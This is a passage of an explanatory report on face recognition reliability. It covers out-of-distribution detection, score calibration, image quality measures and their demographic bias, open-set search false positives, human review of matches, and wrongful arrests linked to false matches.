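House numbers and faces probably have such a gap between them, which helps explain why detectors do well on inputs far from their training data. Common and rare kinds of face blend into each other, with no gap that a developer could specify in advance. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on under-represented faces, though it might still work well on the kinds of face that actually occur.

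### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty and distance don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. For example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks can classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

Scores based on uncertainty can fail because a network may be unsure about familiar pictures or confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a network is unsure which label to give them, although they come from the same source as its training data. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar pictures, and the scores detected these textures no better than guessing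 would. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the softmax share had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent.

Distance-based detection can fail when training didn't require the network to learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

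Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may fail to find it among hundreds of others. Li and colleagues measured this by using the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most informative directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a developer couldn't have chosen them beforehand.

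They also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar features, and treated its remaining errors as a limit that no feature-based detector could beat. This slightly overstates the limit, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But most detectors have no labelled unfamiliar examples, so they are likely to do worse than this classifier.

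Their argument about epistemic uncertainty seems weaker. They point out that unlimited familiar data would make a network's weights almost certain, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian detector did get worse as the training set grew. But only the weights in that network's last layer could vary, and a large training set soon leaves little uncertainty about so few weights. Networks that differ in all their layers could still disagree about inputs far from the training data, though it is less clear whether they would disagree about inputs near it.

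A score can be useful without measuring unfamiliarity directly, as long as it usually correlates with unfamiliarity. This is how the better detectors can catch more than half of the near inputs in some benchmarks. Some failures can also be fixed. The Mahalanobis distance did badly on ImageNet in early tests, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work in which rescaling the features solved much of the problem. They conclude that the fault lay in how the features were arranged, not in the idea of measuring distance.

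Li and colleagues accept that training on many more classes helps, as it did for Dietterich and Guyer, but progress on near inputs is slow. Li and colleagues estimate that even the largest network they tested, which learned from images across the internet, had an unavoidable error of more than 5 percent on a difficult near collection. Some other networks improved suddenly after broader training, but that training had included the collection that the "unfamiliar" pictures came from.

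Balachandran found a similar gap between the information in a network's responses and what a detector can use, by switching off parts of each network in turn and recording how its output changed. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples could use these changes to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples did as well. In the hardest case, online posts about Macintosh computers, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

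The same may be true of faces. Face recognisers group people by race, and one often matched people with a genetic syndrome to others who had it, so embeddings can contain signs that a face belongs to a particular group. A developer with labelled photographs of the group could probably train a classifier to find those signs. Without such photographs, a detector would have to rely on distance from the training data. A nearest-neighbour score could flag unfamiliar faces whose embeddings lie in a region with few training embeddings, even if they are crowded together there, but it would miss those that lie among the embeddings of familiar faces, as the dogs did among the cats.

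## Do a face recogniser's own scores show when it is unsure?

Face recognition software already computes two kinds of score that might reveal an unfamiliar face: a similarity score for a pair of photographs and an image quality score for a single photograph. Similarity scores are a poor guide because the network crowds together the faces it separates worst, which raises their scores. Most quality scores respond to blur, pose and lighting rather than to an unfamiliar kind of face, although one has been lower for groups that the recogniser handled badly.

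### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. To show how little a raw score means, Grother uses four algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, and gives the false match rate (FMR) that would result from using each score as the threshold.

| Algorithm | Score | Impostor pairs that score as high | Result |
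|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | About 1 in 2 | Failed match |

NEC's old algorithm gave a higher number than Paravision's new one, but its score is much weaker evidence that both pictures show Lennon. Converting each score to an FMR puts the algorithms on a common scale. The FMR still isn't the chance that a match is wrong, because it describes only impostor pairs. That chance also depends on how often genuine pairs get such a score, and on how common genuine pairs are in the first place. For a score *s*, the probability that the photographs show one person is

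$$P(\text{same} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, g(s)}{\pi\, g(s) + (1-\pi)\, h(s)}$$

Here g(s) is the density of genuine pairs at score s, h(s) is the density of impostor pairs at that score, and π is the share of comparisons that are genuine. The table applies the formula to the invented scores from earlier sections. The middle row repeats the earlier result for a score of 0.25 when half of all pairs are genuine, and the other rows change only π.

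| Share of comparisons that are genuine | Chance of a match, familiar faces | Chance of a match, crowded faces |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | 94% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.02% |

The first row might describe a phone that its owner unlocks many times a day, and the last row a system that mostly compares strangers. The same score can mean near certainty on the phone but almost nothing in the other system.

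To convert scores properly, a developer therefore needs an estimate of π, as well as genuine and impostor pairs of the right kind of face, photographed under the conditions in which the system will be used. Such pairs are hard to get for a rare kind of face. The Down syndrome study, for example, had too few people to measure an FMR far below 1 in 1,000, and it had no genuine pairs photographed years apart.

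That study also found that, in one commercial system, about 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people with Down syndrome scored 0.8 or higher. Pairs of different celebrities rarely scored above 0.30, so an operator who had calibrated the system on celebrities would have treated a score of 0.8 as a certain match.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can output a percentage when a user asks whether two photographs show the same person. That percentage is useful only if somebody has checked its calibration separately for each kind of face.

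### The length of the embedding

A similarity score belongs to a pair, so it can't show which photograph caused a problem. Several methods instead compute a number for each photograph. The simplest uses the length of the embedding, which ordinary recognisers discard when they scale every embedding to length 1. MagFace, a recogniser from 2021, learns to make this length reflect image quality. Its loss for a photograph of person *y* is

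$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m(a))}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m(a))} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}} + \lambda\, g(a)$$

The first part is the ArcFace loss, except that the margin m(a) grows with the embedding's length *a*. The second part is a penalty, weighted by λ, that shrinks as the embedding gets longer. Training therefore favours long embeddings but requires them to meet a larger margin.

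Suppose the shortest embeddings get a margin of 25 degrees and the longest get 45, and the nearest wrong centre is 80 degrees away. A clear photograph 30 degrees from its own centre meets even the 45-degree margin, because 30 plus 45 is less than 80. Lengthening its embedding from the shortest to the longest raises the first part of its loss from almost nothing to 0.004, so the penalty outweighs the increase and the embedding grows. For a blurred photograph 60 degrees from its own centre, the same change would raise that part of the loss from 5.5 to 27.7, so training keeps the embedding short.

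After training, the network computes the embedding's length from the picture alone. It has learned which pictures were hard to place among the people in the training set, and many of those were blurred or showed an extreme pose. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar kind of face may still look like an easy picture. This would explain why MagFace gave people with Down syndrome almost the same average quality score as celebrities, even though it also gave high similarity scores to impostor pairs in the Down syndrome group. Both scores can be high because a long embedding can point in nearly the same direction as a stranger's.

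### Embeddings with a variance

Probabilistic Face Embeddings, which Yichun Shi and Anil Jain introduced in 2019, attach an uncertainty to every number in the embedding. The network produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each entry, so a photograph becomes a small cloud of possible embeddings rather than a point. To compare photographs *i* and *j*, the method computes how likely it is that both came from the same true embedding:

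$$s(i,j) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{il}-\mu_{jl})^2}{\sigma_{il}^2+\sigma_{jl}^2} + \log(\sigma_{il}^2+\sigma_{jl}^2)\right] - \frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

*D* is the number of entries. The first term in the brackets penalises a difference between the photographs, but less when either is uncertain. The second term penalises uncertainty, because otherwise a network could reduce the penalty for any difference by assigning large variances. The table shows the contribution of a single entry, without the constant at the end.

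| Difference between the means | Two clear photographs (variances add up to 0.01) | One or both blurred (variances add up to 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | −5.70 | 0.26 |

When the means agree, two clear photographs are stronger evidence of a match than two blurred ones. When the means differ by 0.4, the clear photographs are strong evidence against a match, while the blurred ones are inconclusive. An ordinary cosine score doesn't account for this difference between clear and blurred photographs.

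The network learns the variances from genuine pairs, which are photographs of the same person. It learns how far such photographs tend to scatter and predicts more scatter when a photograph is poor, so the variances measure aleatoric uncertainty. It isn't trained to give a large variance to an unfamiliar kind of face, so two sharp photographs of different people whose embeddings are crowded together could get close means, small variances and a high score. The method would then be more confident in the false match than if the photographs had been blurred.

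### Stability under dropout

SER-FIQ, short for stochastic embedding robustness, applies dropout to a face recogniser. It runs the same photograph through the network many times and measures how much the embedding moves. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*, give the score for an image *I* as

$$q(I) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{r}}$$

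Here *r* is almost exactly the average straight-line distance between pairs of the 100 embeddings the method computes for the photograph. The score is 1 if all 100 embeddings are identical, about 0.76 if the average distance is 0.5, and about 0.54 if it is 1.

SER-FIQ needs no training of its own and no examples of good and bad pictures. It works directly on the recogniser in use, so it is more likely than the other measures to respond to that recogniser's gaps. But Terhörst and colleagues apply dropout only to the last layer, so all 100 versions share the layers before it. If those layers never learned to measure the detail that separates two people, the 100 versions can all produce nearly the same embedding even though it fits both people.

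### Scores learned from recognition results

Other measures train a separate predictor. The developer first labels photographs by how well a recogniser handled them, then trains a model to predict the label from the photograph or its embedding. Best-Rowden and Jain, whose method Terhörst and colleagues tested, use the label

$$z = \frac{s^G - \mu^I}{\sigma^I}$$

where s^G is the photograph's genuine score and μ^I and σ^I are the mean and standard deviation of its impostor scores. If the genuine score is 0.60 and the impostor scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the label is 10. If crowding raises the impostor mean to 0.10, the label falls to 8.3, even though the picture is just as sharp.

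CR-FIQA uses a similar idea with the centres in the classifying layer. Its label is the cosine between a photograph and its own centre, divided by one plus the cosine with the nearest wrong centre. If a photograph's cosine with its own centre is 0.8, its label is 0.67 when the nearest wrong cosine is 0.2 and 0.53 when it is 0.5. *ViT-FIQA* (Atzori, Boutros and Damer, 2025) brings quality prediction to vision transformers. Its network receives an extra learned input, the quality token, alongside the pieces of the image, and turns this token into a single score for how useful the image will be.

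So these labels reflect crowding, unlike a measurement of blur. But when a stranger uses the system, they have no centre and usually no known impostor scores, so the predictor must estimate the label from the photograph. It can learn that a certain kind of face tends to get low labels only if it trained on such faces. For a kind missing from the training data, its estimate will probably depend on sharpness and pose.

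### The international standard

ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for face image quality, includes an overall score, called the unified quality score, and separate measures. OFIQ, the free software that implements the standard, computes the overall score with a MagFace network, according to *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026). The score therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of embedding length. In Busch's examples, it ranges from 84 for a good portrait to 7 for a very poor picture.

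The separate measures include head pose, uneven lighting, background and whether the eyes are open. They make it possible to tell a person what to change. For example, the software divides the gap between the lips by the distance from the eyes to the chin to check whether the mouth is open, and can prompt the person to close it.

None of these separate measures is designed to detect an unfamiliar face, but some could react to one by accident. A person whose facial palsy keeps the mouth partly open could fail the mouth measure in every photograph, and the advice to close it would be useless. Busch's definition of quality allows for this by distinguishing a sample's fidelity to its source from its character, which depends on the source itself. He gives a scarred fingerprint as an example of poor character. A low score may therefore be due to the photograph or to the person, and a new photograph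 can help only in the first case.

### Do badly recognised groups get lower quality scores?

Terhörst and colleagues tested four quality measures with two recognisers, FaceNet and ArcFace, both trained on a collection in which more than half of the faces were white. They first measured each recogniser's false non-match rate (FNMR) at an FMR of 0.1 percent. The figures for ethnicity and pose come from ColorFERET, which contains photographs taken under controlled conditions, and the figures for age come from Adience, which contains everyday pictures.

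| Group of photographs | FNMR, FaceNet | FNMR, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 10.79% | 2.55% |
| Asian people | 33.90% | 6.63% |
| Black people | 31.34% | 6.41% |
| Children aged 0 to 2 | 80.02% | 18.81% |
| People aged 60 and over | 11.32% | 1.67% |
| Frontal views | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Profile views | 30.95% | 12.29% |

They then raised the cut-off on each quality measure and tracked each group's share of the remaining photographs. A group's share shrank if its photographs scored lower than others on that measure. The results differed considerably between the four measures.

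| Quality measure | Profile views | Asian and black people | Young children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology's commercial product | Much lower | Little difference | Lower |
| Best-Rowden | No difference | Lower, most clearly for black people with ArcFace | Lower |
| FaceQnet | Lower | Not lower; Asian people scored highest | Lower |
| SER-FIQ | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The paper concludes that quality measures give lower scores to the groups that the recogniser handles badly. That is true for young children, but for ethnicity it is true of only two of the four measures. FaceQnet gave Asian people the highest scores, even though FaceNet, the recogniser it had learned from, failed most often on them and wrongly rejected a third of their genuine pairs.

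SER-FIQ came closest to a warning sign and was also the best of the four at predicting false non-matches overall. Its low scores for the Asian and black volunteers seem to reflect something about how the recogniser handles their faces, rather than simply worse photographs. ArcFace made almost no errors on frontal views, so most of the difference in error rates probably comes from photographs taken at an angle, and one group may have had more of them. But if extra profile views explained the low SER-FIQ scores, Neurotechnology's product should have given those groups low scores too, because it scored profile views much lower. It hardly distinguished the ethnic groups.

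Terhörst and colleagues trained the Best-Rowden predictor on photographs of which about 80 percent showed black people, yet it gave black people lower scores. They conclude that the recogniser's embeddings influence the scores more than the predictor's own training data do. Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, likewise expect quality measures to depend heavily on the recogniser they use. The predictor could learn from its many black faces that the recogniser struggled with them, but it could not have learned this about a group missing from both its training data and the recogniser's.

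The groups in this test were present in the training data, but less common. A more direct test would train two copies of a recogniser, one with photographs of a group and one without, and use both to compute SER-FIQ scores for the same set of test photographs. Lighting and pose then couldn't explain a drop in the left-out group's scores. The test would also have to check whether the individual photographs with low scores were the ones the recogniser got wrong, because a small drop across the whole group wouldn't help an operator decide which matches to doubt.

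### Should a fair quality score differ between groups?

In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences when they ran all the measures in the ISO standard on four sets of photographs and compared the results by age, gender and skin tone. Because software can't reliably measure skin tone from a photograph, they labelled 902 people by hand on the Monk scale.

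The unified quality score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones, and none of the measures differed clearly by age or gender. But two measures gave darker skin lower values: average brightness and dynamic range, which reflects the spread between light and dark in the picture. Kabbani and colleagues consider that unacceptable, since these are supposed to measure the lighting and not the person. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, the developers of OFIQ are improving some of its checks for version 2, including the one for underexposure.

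The study relied on comparing plots of the scores, and one of its sets contained only 19 people. It also didn't measure recognition errors, so it doesn't show whether the recogniser was equally accurate for groups with equal scores. Kabbani and colleagues call their results promising, and they are if the score is used to decide whether somebody must take another photograph. But an operator can't tell from a score that is the same for every group that the recogniser works less well for one of them.

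Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) at NIST also prefer equal scores. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, they compare quality measures for men and women born in six regions of the world, and count identical distributions across groups as ideal. They worry that a cut-off on quality could reject more photographs from some groups than from others. Terhörst and colleagues share this concern, but also see a use for unequal scores. They argue that at a passport gate, where lighting and pose are controlled, a low score should alert the operator to a likely error.

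Much of this disagreement is about what happens after a low score. If the system refuses the photograph, a person whose face the network handles badly may keep trying without success. If it sends the case to a trained officer, the low score protects that person from a wrong automatic decision, but they are checked more often. A developer could keep two scores, one for the state of the photograph, which should be the same for every group, and one for the recogniser's reliability, which should be lower wherever the recogniser is worse.

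### How well do low scores predict failures?

Even for ordinary faces, a low image quality score only weakly predicts that a match will fail. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, all found that poor scores don't always predict matching failures.

NIST judges a quality measure by discarding the photographs with the lowest scores and checking whether this removes recognition errors. Yang (2025) illustrates the method with eight photographs in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*. Recognition software compares each photograph with a good picture of the same person.

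| Quality score | Similarity score | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 94 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 74 | 0.60 | No |
| 68 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 57 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 32 | 0.72 | No |
| 29 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 27 | 0.57 | No |

Three of the eight photographs fail, so the FNMR is 37.5 percent. Discarding the photograph with the lowest quality removes a failure and lowers the rate to 29 percent. Discarding the next one removes a photograph that matched well, and the rate rises to 33 percent. Discarding a third removes another failure and lowers the rate to 20 percent. The remaining failure is the photograph with a quality of 74. A perfect measure would have given the three failures the lowest scores, so discarding three photographs would have lowered the rate to zero.

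NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes the real test, in which 15 accurate algorithms compare webcam photographs from airport arrivals with good visa-style portraits. NIST sets the threshold so that 1 percent of genuine pairs fail to match. A perfect quality measure would then bring the false non-match rate (FNMR) to zero by discarding the worst 1 percent of photographs, but the actual measures give good scores to some photographs that fail to match. They are better at finding the few least recognisable photographs than at finding a larger group of moderately difficult ones.

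The DHS study tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had scored very low, and that filtering by quality did not substantially reduce error rates. Retaking a photograph took time and in some cases did not significantly improve quality. But the researchers thought OFIQ could help choose the best of several pictures of one person.

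Busch replied that the size of the dataset and the choice of systems make the study less relevant to the large government programmes for which OFIQ is meant. He also pointed out that OFIQ is the best measure in NIST's test. Both sides can be right, because OFIQ can rank photographs better than its rivals and still be of little use with a very accurate recogniser. As recognisers improve, a larger share of the low scores are false alarms. Suppose a recogniser fails on 3 of 1,000 travellers, and a quality cut-off flags 50 of the 1,000. Even if all three failures are among the 50, the other 47 would have matched.

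The failures that remain may also depend less on the quality of the photograph. Grother lists very poor quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining causes of false non-matches. A sharp, well-lit photograph taken after an injury can still fail to match one taken before it.

### Why quality tests leave out false matches

NIST's quality test counts only false non-matches, whereas crowding mainly causes false matches. NIST leaves out false matches because they come from biology as well as from bad photographs, so counting them would make quality measures hard to compare. Some algorithms falsely match overexposed pictures, and a warning about such pictures would be useful. But two excellent photographs of sisters can also produce a false match, and high quality scores for those photographs would be correct.

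Poor images can raise the false match rate. Grother shows an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high similarity score with a sharper photograph of a different person, and he warns operators to keep such abnormal inputs away from neural networks. False matches also become more common as faces turn away from the camera. This fits the idea that different people's embeddings have a large part in common when the signal is weak. A quality score would probably flag the tiny image, but it would be much less likely to flag sharp, frontal photographs of two people with Down syndrome. Missing those photographs would not lower a measure's score in NIST's test.

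## What happens when the person is not in the database?

A search ranks the stored faces by how similar they are to the new image, so some face always comes first, even if the database has no photograph of the person. To report that there is no match, the system also needs a similarity threshold that the top candidate can fail to reach, or another test of whether that candidate is the right person. Researchers use the term open-set identification for searches where the person may not be in the database.

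NIST describes two ways of running a search. A system that acts without human review, such as one that checks passengers boarding an aircraft, returns only candidates whose scores reach a threshold. Police investigators have traditionally used no threshold. Their systems return a fixed number of candidates, for example eight, for an investigator to judge, however low the scores are. This helps if the person in the picture is in the gallery, because a correct match with a low score stays on the list. If the person is absent, all eight candidates are wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100 percent however good the algorithm is.

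### How the risk grows with the gallery

With a threshold, the system handles a search for an absent person correctly only if every stored face scores too low. The chance that one comparison avoids a false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *N* of them do is that number multiplied by itself *N* times. The FPIR is what remains:

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

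Suppose the gallery has 100,000 faces and the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in a million. The chance that a search for an absent person matches no one is 0.999999 to the power 100,000, or about 90.5 percent, so about 9.5 percent of these searches return someone. If the FMR is ten times higher, as it can be for some groups, about 63 percent do.

| Faces in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
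|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

When the FPIR is small, it is roughly *N* times the FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives. Operators usually respond by raising the threshold, which makes the search miss more people who are in the gallery. For a gallery of 19 million photographs, about the size of the UK's police database, an FPIR of 1 percent would require an FMR of about 1 in 2 billion.

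The 63 percent figure is for a gallery made up entirely of the group with the higher FMR. Real galleries are mixed, and in NIST's tests false matches between groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for an absent woman then returns someone 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for an absent man, even though the gallery has four times as many men.

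A low FPIR can still produce many false alarms if nearly everyone scanned is absent from the gallery. NIST's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an FMR of 1 in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm, so with 10,000 honest visitors a day, the staff can expect five false alarms. If one real cheat also came each day and the system always detected that person, five of every six alarms would still be false.

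The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a similar problem when it used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Regulators found thousands of false positives and later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, staff confronted customers because of bad matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. False positives were more frequent in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. According to the report, low-quality pictures and poor staff training also contributed. Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, which would have exposed more people there to false alarms even if the error rates had been equal.

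### Where the formula breaks down

The formula uses one FMR for everybody, but some people resemble others much more than average. Suppose the average FMR is 1 in 100,000, but half the people never produce a false match and the other half produce 2 per 100,000 comparisons. With a gallery of 100,000, the formula predicts an FPIR of 63 percent. The true figure is 43 percent, the average of zero for the first half and 86 percent for the second. Using an average FMR can therefore overestimate the total number of false positives while underestimating the rate for some people.

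NIST also warns that some search algorithms don't compare the new image with each stored face separately. Some adjust each score based on the other scores in the search, so the result depends on who else is in the gallery. Others organise the gallery in advance, for example by linking stored faces in a network, and skip most of the comparisons. With some algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A buyer can't calculate the FPIR of such a system from its FMR and needs results from real searches.

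### Checking the candidate's other photographs

A threshold normally uses only the highest score. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at where the top candidate's other photographs rank. Suppose the gallery has four photographs of each person. If the top candidate is the right person, the other three should rank close behind, perhaps at 2, 3 and 5. If the person is absent, the top photograph may have come first because it happens to share an expression, a beard or a pattern of light with the search image. The candidate's other photographs may lack that feature and rank much lower, perhaps at 40, 300 and 1,200.

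The researchers used photographs of about 9,000 people from MORPH, a collection often used to study ageing and demographic differences. They searched for each person twice, once with that person's other photographs in the gallery and once without them. They then trained a small neural network to tell from the three ranks whether the person had been in the gallery, and tested it on searches not used in training. The person was in the gallery for half the searches, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the accuracy for African American men with three of the four recognisers.

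| Recogniser | Sharp image | Blurred | Low resolution | Distorted by air turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.5% | 70.0% | 54.1% | 80.1% |
| ArcFace | 95.5% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| AdaFace | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% |

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the recogniser. With FaceNet, an older network trained without a margin, it was no better than guessing on low-resolution images of women. With AdaFace, which was designed for low-quality images, it still worked well. Accuracy was similar across demographic groups, though somewhat lower for women in some conditions. On low-resolution images with AdaFace, it was 89.6 percent for African American women. Results were similar on a second collection of photographs.

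Bhatta and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary threshold. On sharp images of African American men, the threshold was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the new method. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the researchers set the threshold for an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, and a lower threshold would have missed fewer of the people who were in the gallery. If the threshold they used met that target, nearly all its errors were misses, and it must have missed about 57 percent of those people.

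The new method may also have produced many more false positives than the threshold did. It was wrong in 2.3 percent of searches, and if those errors were split evenly between people in the database and people missing from it, its FPIR would be about 1 in 44. A fairer comparison is with CAFace, which combines a person's photographs before comparing them. CAFace was right 87.1 percent of the time on sharp images. On low-resolution images, it was right 93.5 percent of the time, and the new method 93.3 percent.

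Many galleries have too few photographs of each person for this method. It needs at least one extra photograph of the top candidate, and in tests by Bhatta and colleagues its accuracy levelled off only at three. They cite a NIST evaluation with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, or about two each. They also trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and image type, which would be difficult for a rare kind of face.

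Rare faces could cause another problem, which nobody has tested. These tests would not reveal it because each search used a gallery of people from a single demographic group, so the top candidate's photographs were ranked against those of many similar people. Suppose a large gallery includes only one person with Down syndrome, and the police search for somebody else with the condition. If the network places the two close together, all four of the stored person's photographs could rank at the top. The classifier relies on agreement among a candidate's photographs, so it would wrongly indicate that the search had found the right person.

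### Can people catch the false matches?

Many organisations rely on a person to reject false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people without special training do this. They ran four commercial algorithms on good photographs of about 2,100 people and found pairs of different people whom each algorithm scored as similar. They sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band.

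The study had 801 reviewers. Each saw 12 pairs of photographs chosen with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. Reviewers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "certainly different" to "certainly the same", and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The table shows how often reviewers said that the photographs showed the same person. The figure for the middle band was calculated from the study's other statistics.

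| Pairs shown to reviewers | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Strangers, FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Strangers, FMR between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Strangers, FMR between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |
| Genuine pairs | 67% |

Even in the strictest band, reviewers caught about four in five false matches, so human review clearly helps. But they also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. They were about three times as likely to accept a genuine pair as a false one, so a reviewer's agreement is fairly weak evidence. If half the matches that reach a reviewer are false, about a quarter of those the reviewer accepts will be false.

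Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds make human oversight harder, because the faces in the remaining false matches look more alike. Each remaining false match is harder to catch, but a strict threshold still reduces the total number of errors. Of 10 million pairs of strangers, about 9,000 would fall in the loosest band, and reviewers would accept about 770 at the rate in the table. About 90 would fall in the strictest band, and reviewers would accept about 19. The numbers of accepted pairs are probably overestimates, since the study used the hardest pairs in each band.

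The choice of algorithm also seemed to matter. In the strictest band, the study's statistics imply that reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29 percent of those from another, even though the four algorithms had similar error rates on their own. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the band, so one or two unusually similar pairs could explain much of the difference.

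Police reviewers usually have a harder task than the study's volunteers. The photographs in the study were sharp and frontal, whereas a picture from a crime scene may be grainy or show only part of a face. The volunteers also didn't know the algorithm's result, while an officer knows that the software suggested the candidate and may be more inclined to agree. Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, but Edakoth and colleagues did not test them.

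The study doesn't show whether reviewers can make up for gaps in a network's training data. A reviewer who knows many people from a certain group may notice differences that the network misses. But people also recognise faces of other races less well than faces of their own race, so a reviewer may struggle with the same faces as the network.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number at more than a dozen. Both counts include only cases that became public, so they don't show how often searches lead to a wrongful arrest.

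One of the men was Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested for a brutal assault. He spent 17 months in jail, and clearing his name took two years. The search image was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which the Federation of American Scientists considers too poor for a reliable identification. Police had no other evidence to support the match when they arrested him.

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, because they believed he had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The restaurant was more than 300 miles from his home, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, is helping him sue the police. Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville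 Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance pictures through its face recognition software. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* describes the result as a "93 percent match". Like any similarity score, this doesn't give the probability that the pictures showed Dillon.

Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon told Good Morning America that it took nearly a year to remove the arrest from his record. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the police based their warrant request partly on the false match and partly on a photo line-up that the match had tainted. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system, disputes that it failed to train officers. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) quotes the office's reply that the results "are never matches" and that officers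 must independently establish probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

In a third case, the prosecutor's office said an 85 percent match and two eyewitness identifications were enough to establish probable cause against Jalil Richardson, according to the local broadcaster Action News Jax. He spent more than 50 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case after evidence showed he had been hundreds of miles away in North Carolina at the time of the crime.

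Two eyewitnesses who confirm a match can both be repeating the software's mistake. When the software is wrong, it picks somebody who looks like the suspect, as the ACLU lawyer Freed-Wessler told Action News Jax. Suppose police put that person's photograph in a line-up with five others that an officer chose by eye. The software has selected the closest face from the whole gallery, so an honest witness may well choose the same person. That choice adds little independent evidence, and it may add none if the witness barely saw the offender.

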